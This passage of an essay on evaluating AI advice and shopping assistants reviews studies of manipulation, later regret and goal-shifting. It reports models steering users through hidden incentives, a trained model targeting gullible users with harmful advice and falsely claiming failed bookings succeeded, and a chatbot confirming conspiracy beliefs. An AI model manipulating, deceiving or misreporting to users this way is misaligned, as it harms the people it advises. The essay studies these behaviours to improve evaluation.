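The switching figures cover only participants who began on the other side. Finance was the only topic in which talking to the model significantly changed what people did with their money.

These studies measured manipulative cues, beliefs and behaviour, but not harm to the participants' own goals. The finance task did give participants a goal, to maximise profit over five years. But the model promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky one to others, and the researchers counted any switch to the promoted fund as a success, whether or not the switch served that goal.

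The task also had no right answer to score against. In the British and American version, the safe fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25%. The risky fund has the higher expected one-year return if more than about 57% of years are good. The descriptions don't give the share of good years, but an evaluator could add it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that Google DeepMind has published the materials for rerunning the studies, and cautions that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

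#### PUPPET

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday advice using PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o. Each person chose a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk. They rated it again after five to ten exchanges.

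In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as increasing the user's dependence on it, or prosocial. The model used the participant's profile in half of the conditions. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but the median change was near zero because some ratings rose and others fell.

The study measured only belief change. A participant's rating of a general statement can't show whether becoming keener on investing left her worse off, because that would depend on her debts and when she needed the money.

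#### Choosing a real book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the nearest human precedent for the phone test, a shopping experiment in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly "sponsored". When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the persuasive chatbot reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

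Because the sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, so the extra sales must have come from persuasion. To see whether people valued their books, the researchers offered each person a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, depending on the condition, but the differences were not significant. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by one in the search condition.

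This doesn't show that the persuasion was harmless, because participants compared the book with a dollar, not with the book they would otherwise have chosen. A reader who values the sponsored book at $1.50 will keep it, even if on her own she would have found one she values at $4.

| Study | Cues or tactics | Beliefs or preferences | Behaviour | Harm to own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Tactics of one agent | Yes | Hypothetical choices only | Partly, using assigned goals |
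| Google DeepMind | Yes, for public policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, with existing detectors | Yes | No | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes | Not directly | Yes | No |

### Why manipulative cues predicted effects poorly

Evaluators can't replace these tests by counting manipulative phrases in the transcript. Google DeepMind counted eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and false promises. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue under explicit steering, against 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but participants' opinions changed about as often in both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their sources were associated with more.

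Shen and colleagues applied four existing detection frameworks to their conversations and compared nine resulting scores with how much each person's beliefs changed. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.05, and the ninth, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues gave one of their agents a list of tactics along with a hidden objective, and the list added almost nothing to the objective's effect.

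The most likely explanation is that the hidden aim worked mainly through what the model chose to mention. The selective pitch, which never mentions the cheap phone, uses none of the eight cues. Pressure may also put people off, or the model may use it mainly with people who are already resisting, and a correlation isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Measurement problems probably weakened the relationship as well. Google DeepMind's automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Shen and colleagues mainly used the absolute size of the belief change, so a conversation that moved someone away from the model's aim counted as much as one that moved them toward it.

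Cues are still worth recording as evidence of process harm, but their number doesn't show whether the user kept what she wanted.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Simulated users are cheap, and an evaluator can run thousands of conversations with them without putting anyone at risk. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o played the user in 1,000 scenarios with each of 13 models, and a GPT-4o judge scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. The total score correlated at −0.89 with an index of how well the simulated user resisted. This correlation looks very different from the results with human users.

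Part of the difference arises because each point in that correlation is an average over 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals. GPT-4o also played both the user and the judge, and as the user it may respond to the same tactics that it labels as manipulative when judging.

Simulating participants can also change the model's behaviour. When Google DeepMind replaced its participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering.

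Experiments with simulated users can still suggest what to look for. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025), a small hackathon study, found that simulated users usually resisted an assistant that openly contradicted their goal. They complied more often when the assistant first agreed with the goal and then gradually changed how they saw the decision. A test that includes only blunt sales pitches would miss this gradual persuasion.

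The choice of task matters as much as the choice of user. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In each of five settings, they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. The rank correlation between settings averaged only 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

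With only six models, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the figure for any one pair of settings means little. But four of the ten correlations were negative, and most should have been clearly positive if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate. So an evaluator can't rely on a model's good score in a negotiation game to judge how it sells phones.

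Even the sales setting can't show whether a model undermines a user's goals, because its scripted buyer had none. The buyer asked five factual questions, and the score was the share of answers that were false or misleading. In an example from Zaman and colleagues, the seller gave a car's mileage as 90,000 km when it was 150,000. A seller that answered all five questions truthfully but recommended the wrong car would have had a perfect score. The product's quality affected honesty far more than the stated incentive did, which is a reason to include some bad phones in the test.

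### Models that learn whom to target

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users described personal problems as they might to a therapist. Most approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the model encouraged something harmful. The model's input also included notes about each user's character.

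The model learned to treat users described as gullible differently from those described as independent. In a demonstration, a chef called Mateo wrote that he had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When notes about him described him as independent, the model offered to help him explore the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

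On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored about the same as it had before training. Filtering the training data sometimes made the problem harder to see. In a separate booking task, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With a filter in place, it learned instead to talk users out of booking.

The model was small and the users were artificial, but the incentive doesn't depend on either. A model that can tell which users will reward bad advice gets the most approval by giving bad advice only to them.

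A random sample of 100 users would contain about two vulnerable ones, and their losses would barely change the average. The evaluator should therefore deliberately recruit more people who might be vulnerable and report their results separately. The model also needs the cues it would have in real use, such as customer profiles and notes from earlier chats. If every test starts with an empty memory, a model that has learned to target certain users has no information to identify them.

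### A test for the phone assistant

To test the shop's assistant, the evaluator recruits people who need a phone, with extra places for impulsive buyers, people in debt and people who know little about phones.

1. *Record the goals.* A week beforehand, an independent interviewer asks each participant about her goals, and a choice experiment estimates how much she would pay for a better camera. It uses invented phones, because real ones would reveal the £200 phone before the assistant had a chance to hide it. A random group skips this step, in case the questions affect what people buy.
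2. *Assign the conditions.* One group chooses from an information sheet written by someone with no stake in the sale. It lists every phone with its price, sample photographs and the full cost of any payment plan. The other groups use the assistant, with no commission, a commission on the £700 phone or a commission on the £200 phone.
3. *Make the choice real.* A lottery picks one participant in twenty, who receives the phone she chose and whatever is left of £700 in cash.
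4. *Score the purchase.* Her shortfall is the value to her of the best phone on offer, minus the value of the one she chose, both after subtracting the price.

The earlier written standard used the shop's ordinary web page as the baseline. The shop controls that page and may have made the cheap phone hard to find there too, so the evaluator changes the baseline to the information sheet before the test begins. Another group could use the web page, to show how the assistant compares with what customers would otherwise see.

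Suppose 60 people in every 100 are savers who, like the user in the earlier choice experiment, would pay £300 extra for the better camera and so have a shortfall of £200 if they buy the £700 phone. The other 40 are photographers who would pay £800 extra, and have a shortfall of £300 if they buy the cheap one. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Bought the £700 phone | Average shortfall, savers | Average shortfall, photographers | Average shortfall, everyone |
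|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sheet | 42% | £20 | £30 | £24 |
| Assistant, no commission | 45% | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| Assistant, commission on £700 phone | 70% | £100 | £0 | £60 |
| Assistant, commission on £200 phone | 27% | £10 | £120 | £54 |

With a commission on the £700 phone, the assistant leaves savers £80 worse off than the sheet does, and photographers £30 better off. Sales figures would show only that more people bought the expensive phone. The overall average, £36 worse than with the sheet, would hide that the assistant undermined one group and helped the other. Moving the commission to the cheap phone reverses the pattern, which suggests that the commission drives the assistant's recommendations, rather than a general bias towards good cameras.

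Removing the commission from the assistant's instructions may not remove its influence. Li found that a mild mention of the platform's interest changed nothing, and the sales models that Zaman and colleagues tested hardly reacted to a stated incentive. But an assistant that the shop has trained on sales may push expensive phones whether or not its instructions mention the commission. The evaluator should therefore test the version that customers use, and also compare the commission-free assistant with the sheet.

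A test should also score the purchase, not just the recommendation. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) points out that an assistant can rank products correctly and still cause a harmful switch by displaying a particular alternative next to the best one. For example, it might list the £200 phone first and put it beside a £700 phone that makes the cheaper phone's camera look poor.

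The weights from the choice experiment will contain errors, so the evaluator should recalculate the shortfalls with somewhat higher and lower values for the camera. As a further check, all participants receive the information sheet after choosing, with the varied order and the day to think required by the written standard, and can then swap phones for free. If many savers swap the £700 phone for the £200 one, their considered choices match the weights. If few do, the weights may be wrong or the assistant may have changed what they want. A follow-up some weeks later can help show which.

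## Checking for later regret and reflective approval

Most people who use a shopping assistant never tell an evaluator their goals beforehand. If a user complains months later, the evaluator has a transcript and a receipt but can no longer record what she wanted when she opened the chat. The evaluator can still ask whether she stands by what she bought. If she doesn't, the assistant may have worked against her reflective aim.

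### Four checks

| Check | What she knows by then | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot | What the assistant told her | Anything she has yet to find out |
| Rating after the consequences | How good the phone is and what it costs her | Phones she never heard of |
| Full-information review | Both phones, their full costs and the shop's commission | Changes in her goals since the purchase |
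| Regret in later conversations | Whatever made her come back | Everyone who doesn't come back |

Suppose the assistant never mentioned the £200 phone. The user gives the chat a thumbs-up because it was quick and friendly. Three months later she has paid three instalments of £35, but she likes the camera and still rates the purchase well, because she thinks every decent phone costs that much. Her view changes only when somebody shows her the £200 phone and some photographs taken with it. She then says she would have bought that one, but she never returns to the chat to say so.

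The full-information review is close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, except that the user also learns about the shop's commission. It takes the most work of the four checks. Companies already collect thumbs-up ratings and transcripts, so the first and last checks provide the most evidence.

### Regret in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

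1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values, or
3. her actions are misaligned with her values.

A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe, falsely, that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure him into ranking economic needs above a forest he cares about. Or he might ask it to draft his public comment because he is short of time, and submit something that doesn't express his position.

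For the phone buyer, a distorted belief might be that cheap phones can't take clear pictures. An inauthentic judgment might be that a home can wait, if she thinks so only because the assistant said it. A misaligned action might be letting the assistant place an order that takes money from the deposit account. Of the three, misaligned action comes closest to undermining her goals, although its definition has no baseline and concerns her values more than any particular goal.

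#### Why they measured potential

A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what she did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these harms. They compare it to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who both controls the medicines and explains the illness. This dependence makes harm possible, but whether harm follows is determined by what the doctor does.

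For value judgments and actions, the potential is largely a matter of how much the user delegates. Someone who lets the assistant manage her love life, and is rightly pleased with the results, still counts as having high potential. So the rates measure exposure to a risk, and an evaluator can't use them to tell how often the assistant undermines users' goals.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of *actualised* disempowerment, such as when a user writes that she regrets following the model's advice, or when she acts on a false belief.

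#### The classifiers

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233 of the 1,499,397. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of potential. It also rated four *amplifying factors* that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, her attachment to the AI, her dependence on it, and her treating it as an authority.

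To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched the person's labels exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the first model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any scale.

Fifty conversations are too few to validate rates this low. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it read as "severe" for distorted beliefs, those errors alone would come to 0.074% of the whole sample, close to the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues report. They say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise estimate.

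#### How often it happened

The table combines figures from the paper with the rates in Anthropic's summary of it.

| Type | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Inauthentic value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Misaligned actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so it can exceed the one before it. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and both potential and signs of actual harm were more common among more vulnerable users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rate they found for distorted beliefs, a chatbot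 with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them.

The misaligned actions were mostly messages to partners, former partners and relatives. Users sent what Claude had drafted, and some came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Users with distorted beliefs had often adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude confirmed, and some ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Anthropic notes that users generally asked for these answers and Claude went along, so in few of these cases was Claude pushing users toward something they hadn't sought.

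#### Approval before and after acting

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that a user had actually made an inauthentic judgment or taken a misaligned action.

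The data do not show that people approve at first and change their minds after acting, because no user rated the same advice twice and the comparison is between different conversations. The classifier often recognised actualised cases because the user had expressed regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. For value judgments, the researchers had found no confirmed example on which to test the classifier. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

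Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They still gave more thumbs-up than average after appearing to act on those beliefs, and most still expressed the beliefs and no regret. This is a serious problem for any test based on regret, because a user is less likely to feel regret the more completely the assistant has misled her. For example, if it convinced the phone buyer that the £200 phone would break within months, she may remain grateful for that advice for years.

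#### What a single transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users across conversations, so their method detects regret only if a user returns to the same conversation and expresses it there. Someone who regrets buying a phone is more likely to complain to her sister than to the chatbot. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. The true rate of regret would be ten times the observed rate if one regretful user in ten says so in the chat, and a thousand times if only one in a thousand does. Transcripts alone can't show which is closer, and the paper recommends interviews, records of several sessions and randomised trials.

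### Asking the same person twice

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected two ratings from the same people. Their browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a topic likely to lead to action, such as shopping or travel. It then monitors the user's Gmail. When she opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows her the old exchange and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

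Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Relevance ratings changed in 54 pairs and fell in 36. Clarity ratings changed in 29 pairs and fell in all of them.

Only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), and that change wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures. The 71 pairs also came from only eight people, and most of the conversations the extension captured were about homework. The interviews are more useful. Some participants had tried the advice, including one whose recipe made less food than expected. Others had checked it, including one who confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy and learned that it had been repealed. One said the repeated surveys had made her more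 suspicious of the model's constant encouragement, so the follow-up itself had changed her opinion.

An evaluator could also wait for an event instead of a fixed date, but would have to choose the event carefully. For a phone, the first matching email would probably be the order confirmation, which arrives before she has taken any pictures. Her first instalment payment would be a better event to wait for.

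#### Training on hindsight

Developers could also use delayed ratings in training. *RLHS* (2025) argues that companies usually train advice chatbots on how satisfied users are at the end of the chat. At that point a user can only rate what she expects to happen, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by raising her expectations. In the proposed method, a real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. Another model then simulates the result, such as whether a product has the features she wanted, and she gives her rating after seeing it.

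Suppose the buyer would rate the £700 phone 6 out of 10 after a month. An assistant that exaggerates the camera's quality might get a 9 at the checkout, while an accurate one would get a 6. Training on checkout ratings therefore rewards exaggeration, unlike training on the later ratings. But the simulation has to include the consequences she cares about. If it covers the photographs and leaves out the deposit, the assistant will still learn to sell her the expensive phone.

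Ordinary training may not correct the problem by itself. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which learns from people's ratings and scores a chatbot's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The earlier Llama experiment, which trained a model directly on simulated users' approval, had a worse result.

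### Whether people who follow AI advice fare better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet *People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that these participants had no lasting gain in well-being compared with those who had a casual conversation.

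So an evaluator shouldn't treat the fact that someone followed advice as a sign that it served her. But the trial doesn't show that the advice was bad, because well-being is a broad measure that even an excellent choice of phone would hardly affect. Participants were also randomly assigned to receive advice, not to follow it, so the trial can't show whether those who followed it did better than they would have by ignoring it. People also don't follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

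Results were better when the outcome was closer to the advice. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a trial in which 517 people received career coaching from a chatbot, a written questionnaire on closely matched topics, or no support. After two weeks, the chatbot group had made 0.33 standard deviations more progress towards their goals than the group without support, but not significantly more than the questionnaire group. The chatbot made people feel more accountable than the questionnaire did. Feeling accountable to an assistant may help someone finish a job application, but it may also make them reluctant to admit that they regret its advice.

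### Whether guided reflection is neutral

The full-information review assumes that a user can think her purchase over without the review pushing her towards an answer. A 2026 trial by Serena Soh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a journal. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, the agent group ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, with a lower sense of purpose but more flexibility about their careers. Most of these differences were below a tenth of a standard deviation.

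In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) looked for the cause in all 17,930 turns of the trial's conversations. The agent praised people in about half of its turns, despite an instruction not to validate them automatically, but the amount of praise didn't predict any outcome. How often the agent asked someone to decide did predict doubt. The journal posed each decision once and accepted any answer, but when people told the agent that they weren't sure or wanted to combine two options, it almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and these commitments were worded less firmly than any other kind.

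In the larger study, participants who received more of these demands ended with more doubt, even after the researchers accounted for their doubt at the start (β = 0.25). This was the only one of 32 associations that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came from 107 people. The agent repeated itself most to people who hesitated, so their hesitation may explain both the demands and the later doubt. In the smaller study, the association was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

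The trial had no group that didn't reflect, so it can't show the effect of reflection itself. It also can't show which group ended up closer to the truth, since someone who becomes less sure of a career after thinking about it for four days may have found a real problem. But the same questions led to different answers depending on who or what asked them. If a chatbot interviewed the phone buyers and kept asking whether they were happy with their choice, it might have caused some of the doubt it recorded. A written form that asks once and accepts "not sure" is safer, and everyone in the comparison has to fill in the same one.

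### How much regret proves

Suppose 40% of buyers whom an assistant undermined later regret the purchase, as do 20% of other buyers. If an evaluator starts with a 0.5 probability that the assistant undermined a particular buyer, her regret raises it to 0.67, while a lack of regret lowers it only to 0.43. If the assistant hides the cheap phone so well that only 20% of the buyers it undermined feel regret, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever she answers, because regret is equally common in both groups.

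*Bad luck* accounts for some of the regret among other buyers. A buyer who drops her phone in a canal will wish she had bought the cheap one, but that doesn't make the advice worse. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly. A comparison group largely corrects for bad luck, because buyers drop their phones at about the same rate whoever recommended them.

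*Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable once it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by telling people how a little-known historical conflict had ended and asking how likely that ending had been. A buyer who falls behind with her deposit may feel that she always knew the phone was a mistake. To check this, the evaluator needs a record of what she expected when she bought it.

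People also get used to things (*adaptation*), so she may stop noticing both how wonderful the camera is and the £35 that leaves her account each month. Her feelings about the purchase will fade, but the effect on her savings will remain. The evaluator should therefore ask for her savings balance as well as her opinion.

Rationalisation hides regret. In 1956, Jack Brehm let women choose between two household products and found that they then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this shift would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed, because choices reveal existing preferences that the first ratings measured imperfectly. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert found in 2002 that photography students liked a print more when they couldn't exchange it for another. So a phone buyer may become happier with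 her purchase on the day the return period ends, even though the phone is the same. A comparison group doesn't fully remove this effect, because the assistant may have given her better justifications for the purchase than an information sheet would.

Regret can also reverse over time. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that people tend to regret recent indulgences, but that this guilt fades with time and a feeling of having missed out on pleasure grows. A woman who regrets the £700 phone within a month of buying it might, ten years later and settled in her flat, wish she had taken better photographs when she was young. Neither date is obviously the right one to use, so the evaluator should choose one in advance.

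Finally, some users never find out what they missed. They report no more regret than anyone else, so neither waiting nor using a comparison group helps, and somebody has to tell them.

### A follow-up for phone buyers

The shop randomly sends half the customers who open its chat to the assistant and half to the information sheet from the earlier test. Nobody records their goals. The evaluator follows up with everyone, including those who bought nothing. If the shop won't do this, or the purchases have already happened, the next best option is to compare the assistant's customers with people who bought from the web page in the same month and had previously spent similar amounts. This comparison is weaker because people who choose to ask an assistant may be less sure of what they want and so more prone to regret.

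Suppose customers can return a phone within 30 days.

1. *On the day*, a random half of the customers rate the chat or the sheet, and write down what they expect from the phone and what they think it will cost in total. The other half skip this, to show whether the questions affect later answers.
2. *After three weeks*, everyone receives the main questionnaire. They have used the phone by then and can still return it.
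3. *After three months*, when several instalments have gone out, they say whether they would buy the same phone again and how their savings have changed.
4. *After a year*, they answer the same two questions, and say whether the phone still works.

The main questionnaire is a written form from someone independent of the shop. It asks each question once, in this order:

1. What have you used the phone for, and how has it gone?
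2. Has anything happened that you couldn't have expected?
3. Which other phones did you know about when you chose?
4. Knowing what you know now, would you make the same choice?
5. Here is a sheet with every phone, its full cost and sample photographs. Take a day. Which one should someone in your position have bought?
6. The shop earns more on the £700 phone. Does that change your answer?
7. Leaving the phone aside, do you object to how the shop advised you?

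People learn about the commission late because the e-book experiment suggested that knowing about it can lower their opinion of the product as well as of the seller. The last question lets them express their annoyance separately and provides evidence about process harm. Anyone who changes her mind can then exchange the phone for free, which tests whether she means it.

The answers might look like this (the figures are invented):

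| Would now choose differently | Assistant | Information sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the sheet (question 4) | 14% | 15% |
| After seeing it (question 5) | 31% | 17% |
| After learning of the commission (question 6) | 37% | 18% |

The answers to question 4 alone would clear the assistant, since its customers regret their purchases no more than the others do. After everyone has seen the sheet, the gap is 14 percentage points, and the answers to question 3 should show whether those extra customers had never heard of the cheap phone. Learning about the commission widens the gap by another five points. Some of that increase may come from customers reasonably reconsidering the advice and some from resentment, so the evaluator should use question 5 for the main result and report question 6 separately.

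To detect a gap of that size reliably, the evaluator needs about 140 replies from each group, which means surveying about 240 customers in each if 60% reply. Customers who feel foolish about their purchase may be the least likely to answer. The shop's returns record covers everyone, so the evaluator can check whether customers who didn't reply returned their phones more often than those who did. If the assistant's customers approve of the £700 phone even after seeing the sheet, the evaluator still has to rule out the possibility that the assistant changed what they care about.

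## Telling counsel from manipulation when the goal itself changes

So far, the user's goals have stayed the same while the evaluator tried to infer them. Suppose instead that the conversation changes them. She comes to the shop's assistant wanting to save for her flat. The assistant shows her photographs taken with the £700 phone, explains how light and framing work, and asks what she would like to take pictures of. By the end she cares about photography for its own sake. She buys the phone, spends her weekends using it, and is glad she bought it.

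Suppose her weight on cost, *w*, was 0.8 before the conversation and 0.3 after it. Steering her from the cheap phone to the expensive one still has an effect of 1 − 2*w*. That effect is −0.6 under her original goals, so the assistant undermined her by that measure, but it is +0.4 under her new goals, which would count as helping her.

### Why neither set of goals settles it

If the evaluator judges an assistant by the user's later goals, any assistant that changes people thoroughly enough will pass. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but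 truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

Judging by her earlier goals has the opposite problem. By that standard, a teacher who gets a bored pupil interested in chemistry has done nothing for him. The standard can also keep people in harmful habits. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If it then serves those wants, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

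A person's goals can change even when an assistant serves the ones they started with. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. If the assistant is judged by his original goals, it should keep encouraging him indefinitely, however miserable he is.

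### Four baselines

An evaluator could instead compare her new goals with the ones she would have had in some other situation. The figures here are invented.

| Goals used as the standard | Weight on cost | Effect of the £700 phone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| That day, if the assistant had said nothing | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| A year later, without the assistant | 0.45 | +0.1 |
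| After long reflection | Unknown | Unknown |

*Her goals before the conversation* are the easiest baseline to measure, because the evaluator can interview her a week earlier. But an evaluator who uses this baseline will attribute every change in her goals since the interview to the assistant, including changes that would have come from reading the shop's own page.

Using *her goals if the assistant had said nothing* avoids that mistake, and a control group can show what those goals would be on average. The evaluator still has to decide what "nothing" means, because the information sheet from the earlier test includes sample photographs, and in this example the photographs alone moved savers from 0.8 to 0.7.

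*The natural drift of her goals* covers a longer period. Perhaps her closest friend is about to take up photography, and she would have joined in within a year. Then the assistant only sped up the change, and the phone is slightly better by this baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to apply this baseline. Ideally, it would compare a recommender's users with people who could see everything on offer and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such people exist, so the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random.

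They tested the idea on simulated users, in a setting designed so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when each step was judged by the preferences its users had at that moment, −0.08 by their initial preferences, and −1.09 by those they would have developed with random recommendations. When the training also rewarded the second and third scores, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, respectively. So, at least in simulation, giving up a modest amount of engagement greatly improved the other two scores.

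Natural drift isn't always good, though. A user left alone may drift into debt or a dull hobby, and under this baseline an assistant that helped her out of either would count as a bad influence.

*The goals she would reach by long reflection* may depend on when she starts reflecting, which is a problem for a standard that otherwise sounds like the best one. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions give her the relevant facts and time to think, but she still thinks with whatever goals she has at that point. An evening's thought might favour the cheap phone if it came before the conversation and the expensive one if it came after. More time may or may not bring the two answers together.

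I would use the second baseline to measure how far the assistant moved her. It doesn't show whether moving her was wrong.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues put the problem into mathematics by extending the Markov decision process, which has a single fixed reward function. In their *dynamic reward* version, a variable θ stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. There are two changes:

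- Her reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.
- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of her next situation and her next cognitive state together. The system's action *a* can therefore change what she wants.

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every goal θ she could come to have. The phone example is ambiguous because a saver would want the assistant to keep quiet about photography, while a photographer would want to hear more. A system *influences* her goals if it makes any of her possible later goals more or less likely than they would have been had it done nothing. This definition covers both good and bad influence.

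The model shows why a system might learn to change people. In one example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before he believes them, he scores exposure at −100. Once he does, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change can beat the best average available without it, a system that maximises this kind of total will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. A shop's assistant could be in this position if photographers enjoy browsing for lenses every month and savers don't.

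Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait raises engagement at once and costs trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. An evaluator can treat them as eight ways to score the same conversation.

| Objective | Goals that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
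| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Permits any influence that leaves her pleased |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Can lock her in, or make her miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can't improve on natural drift |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
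| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
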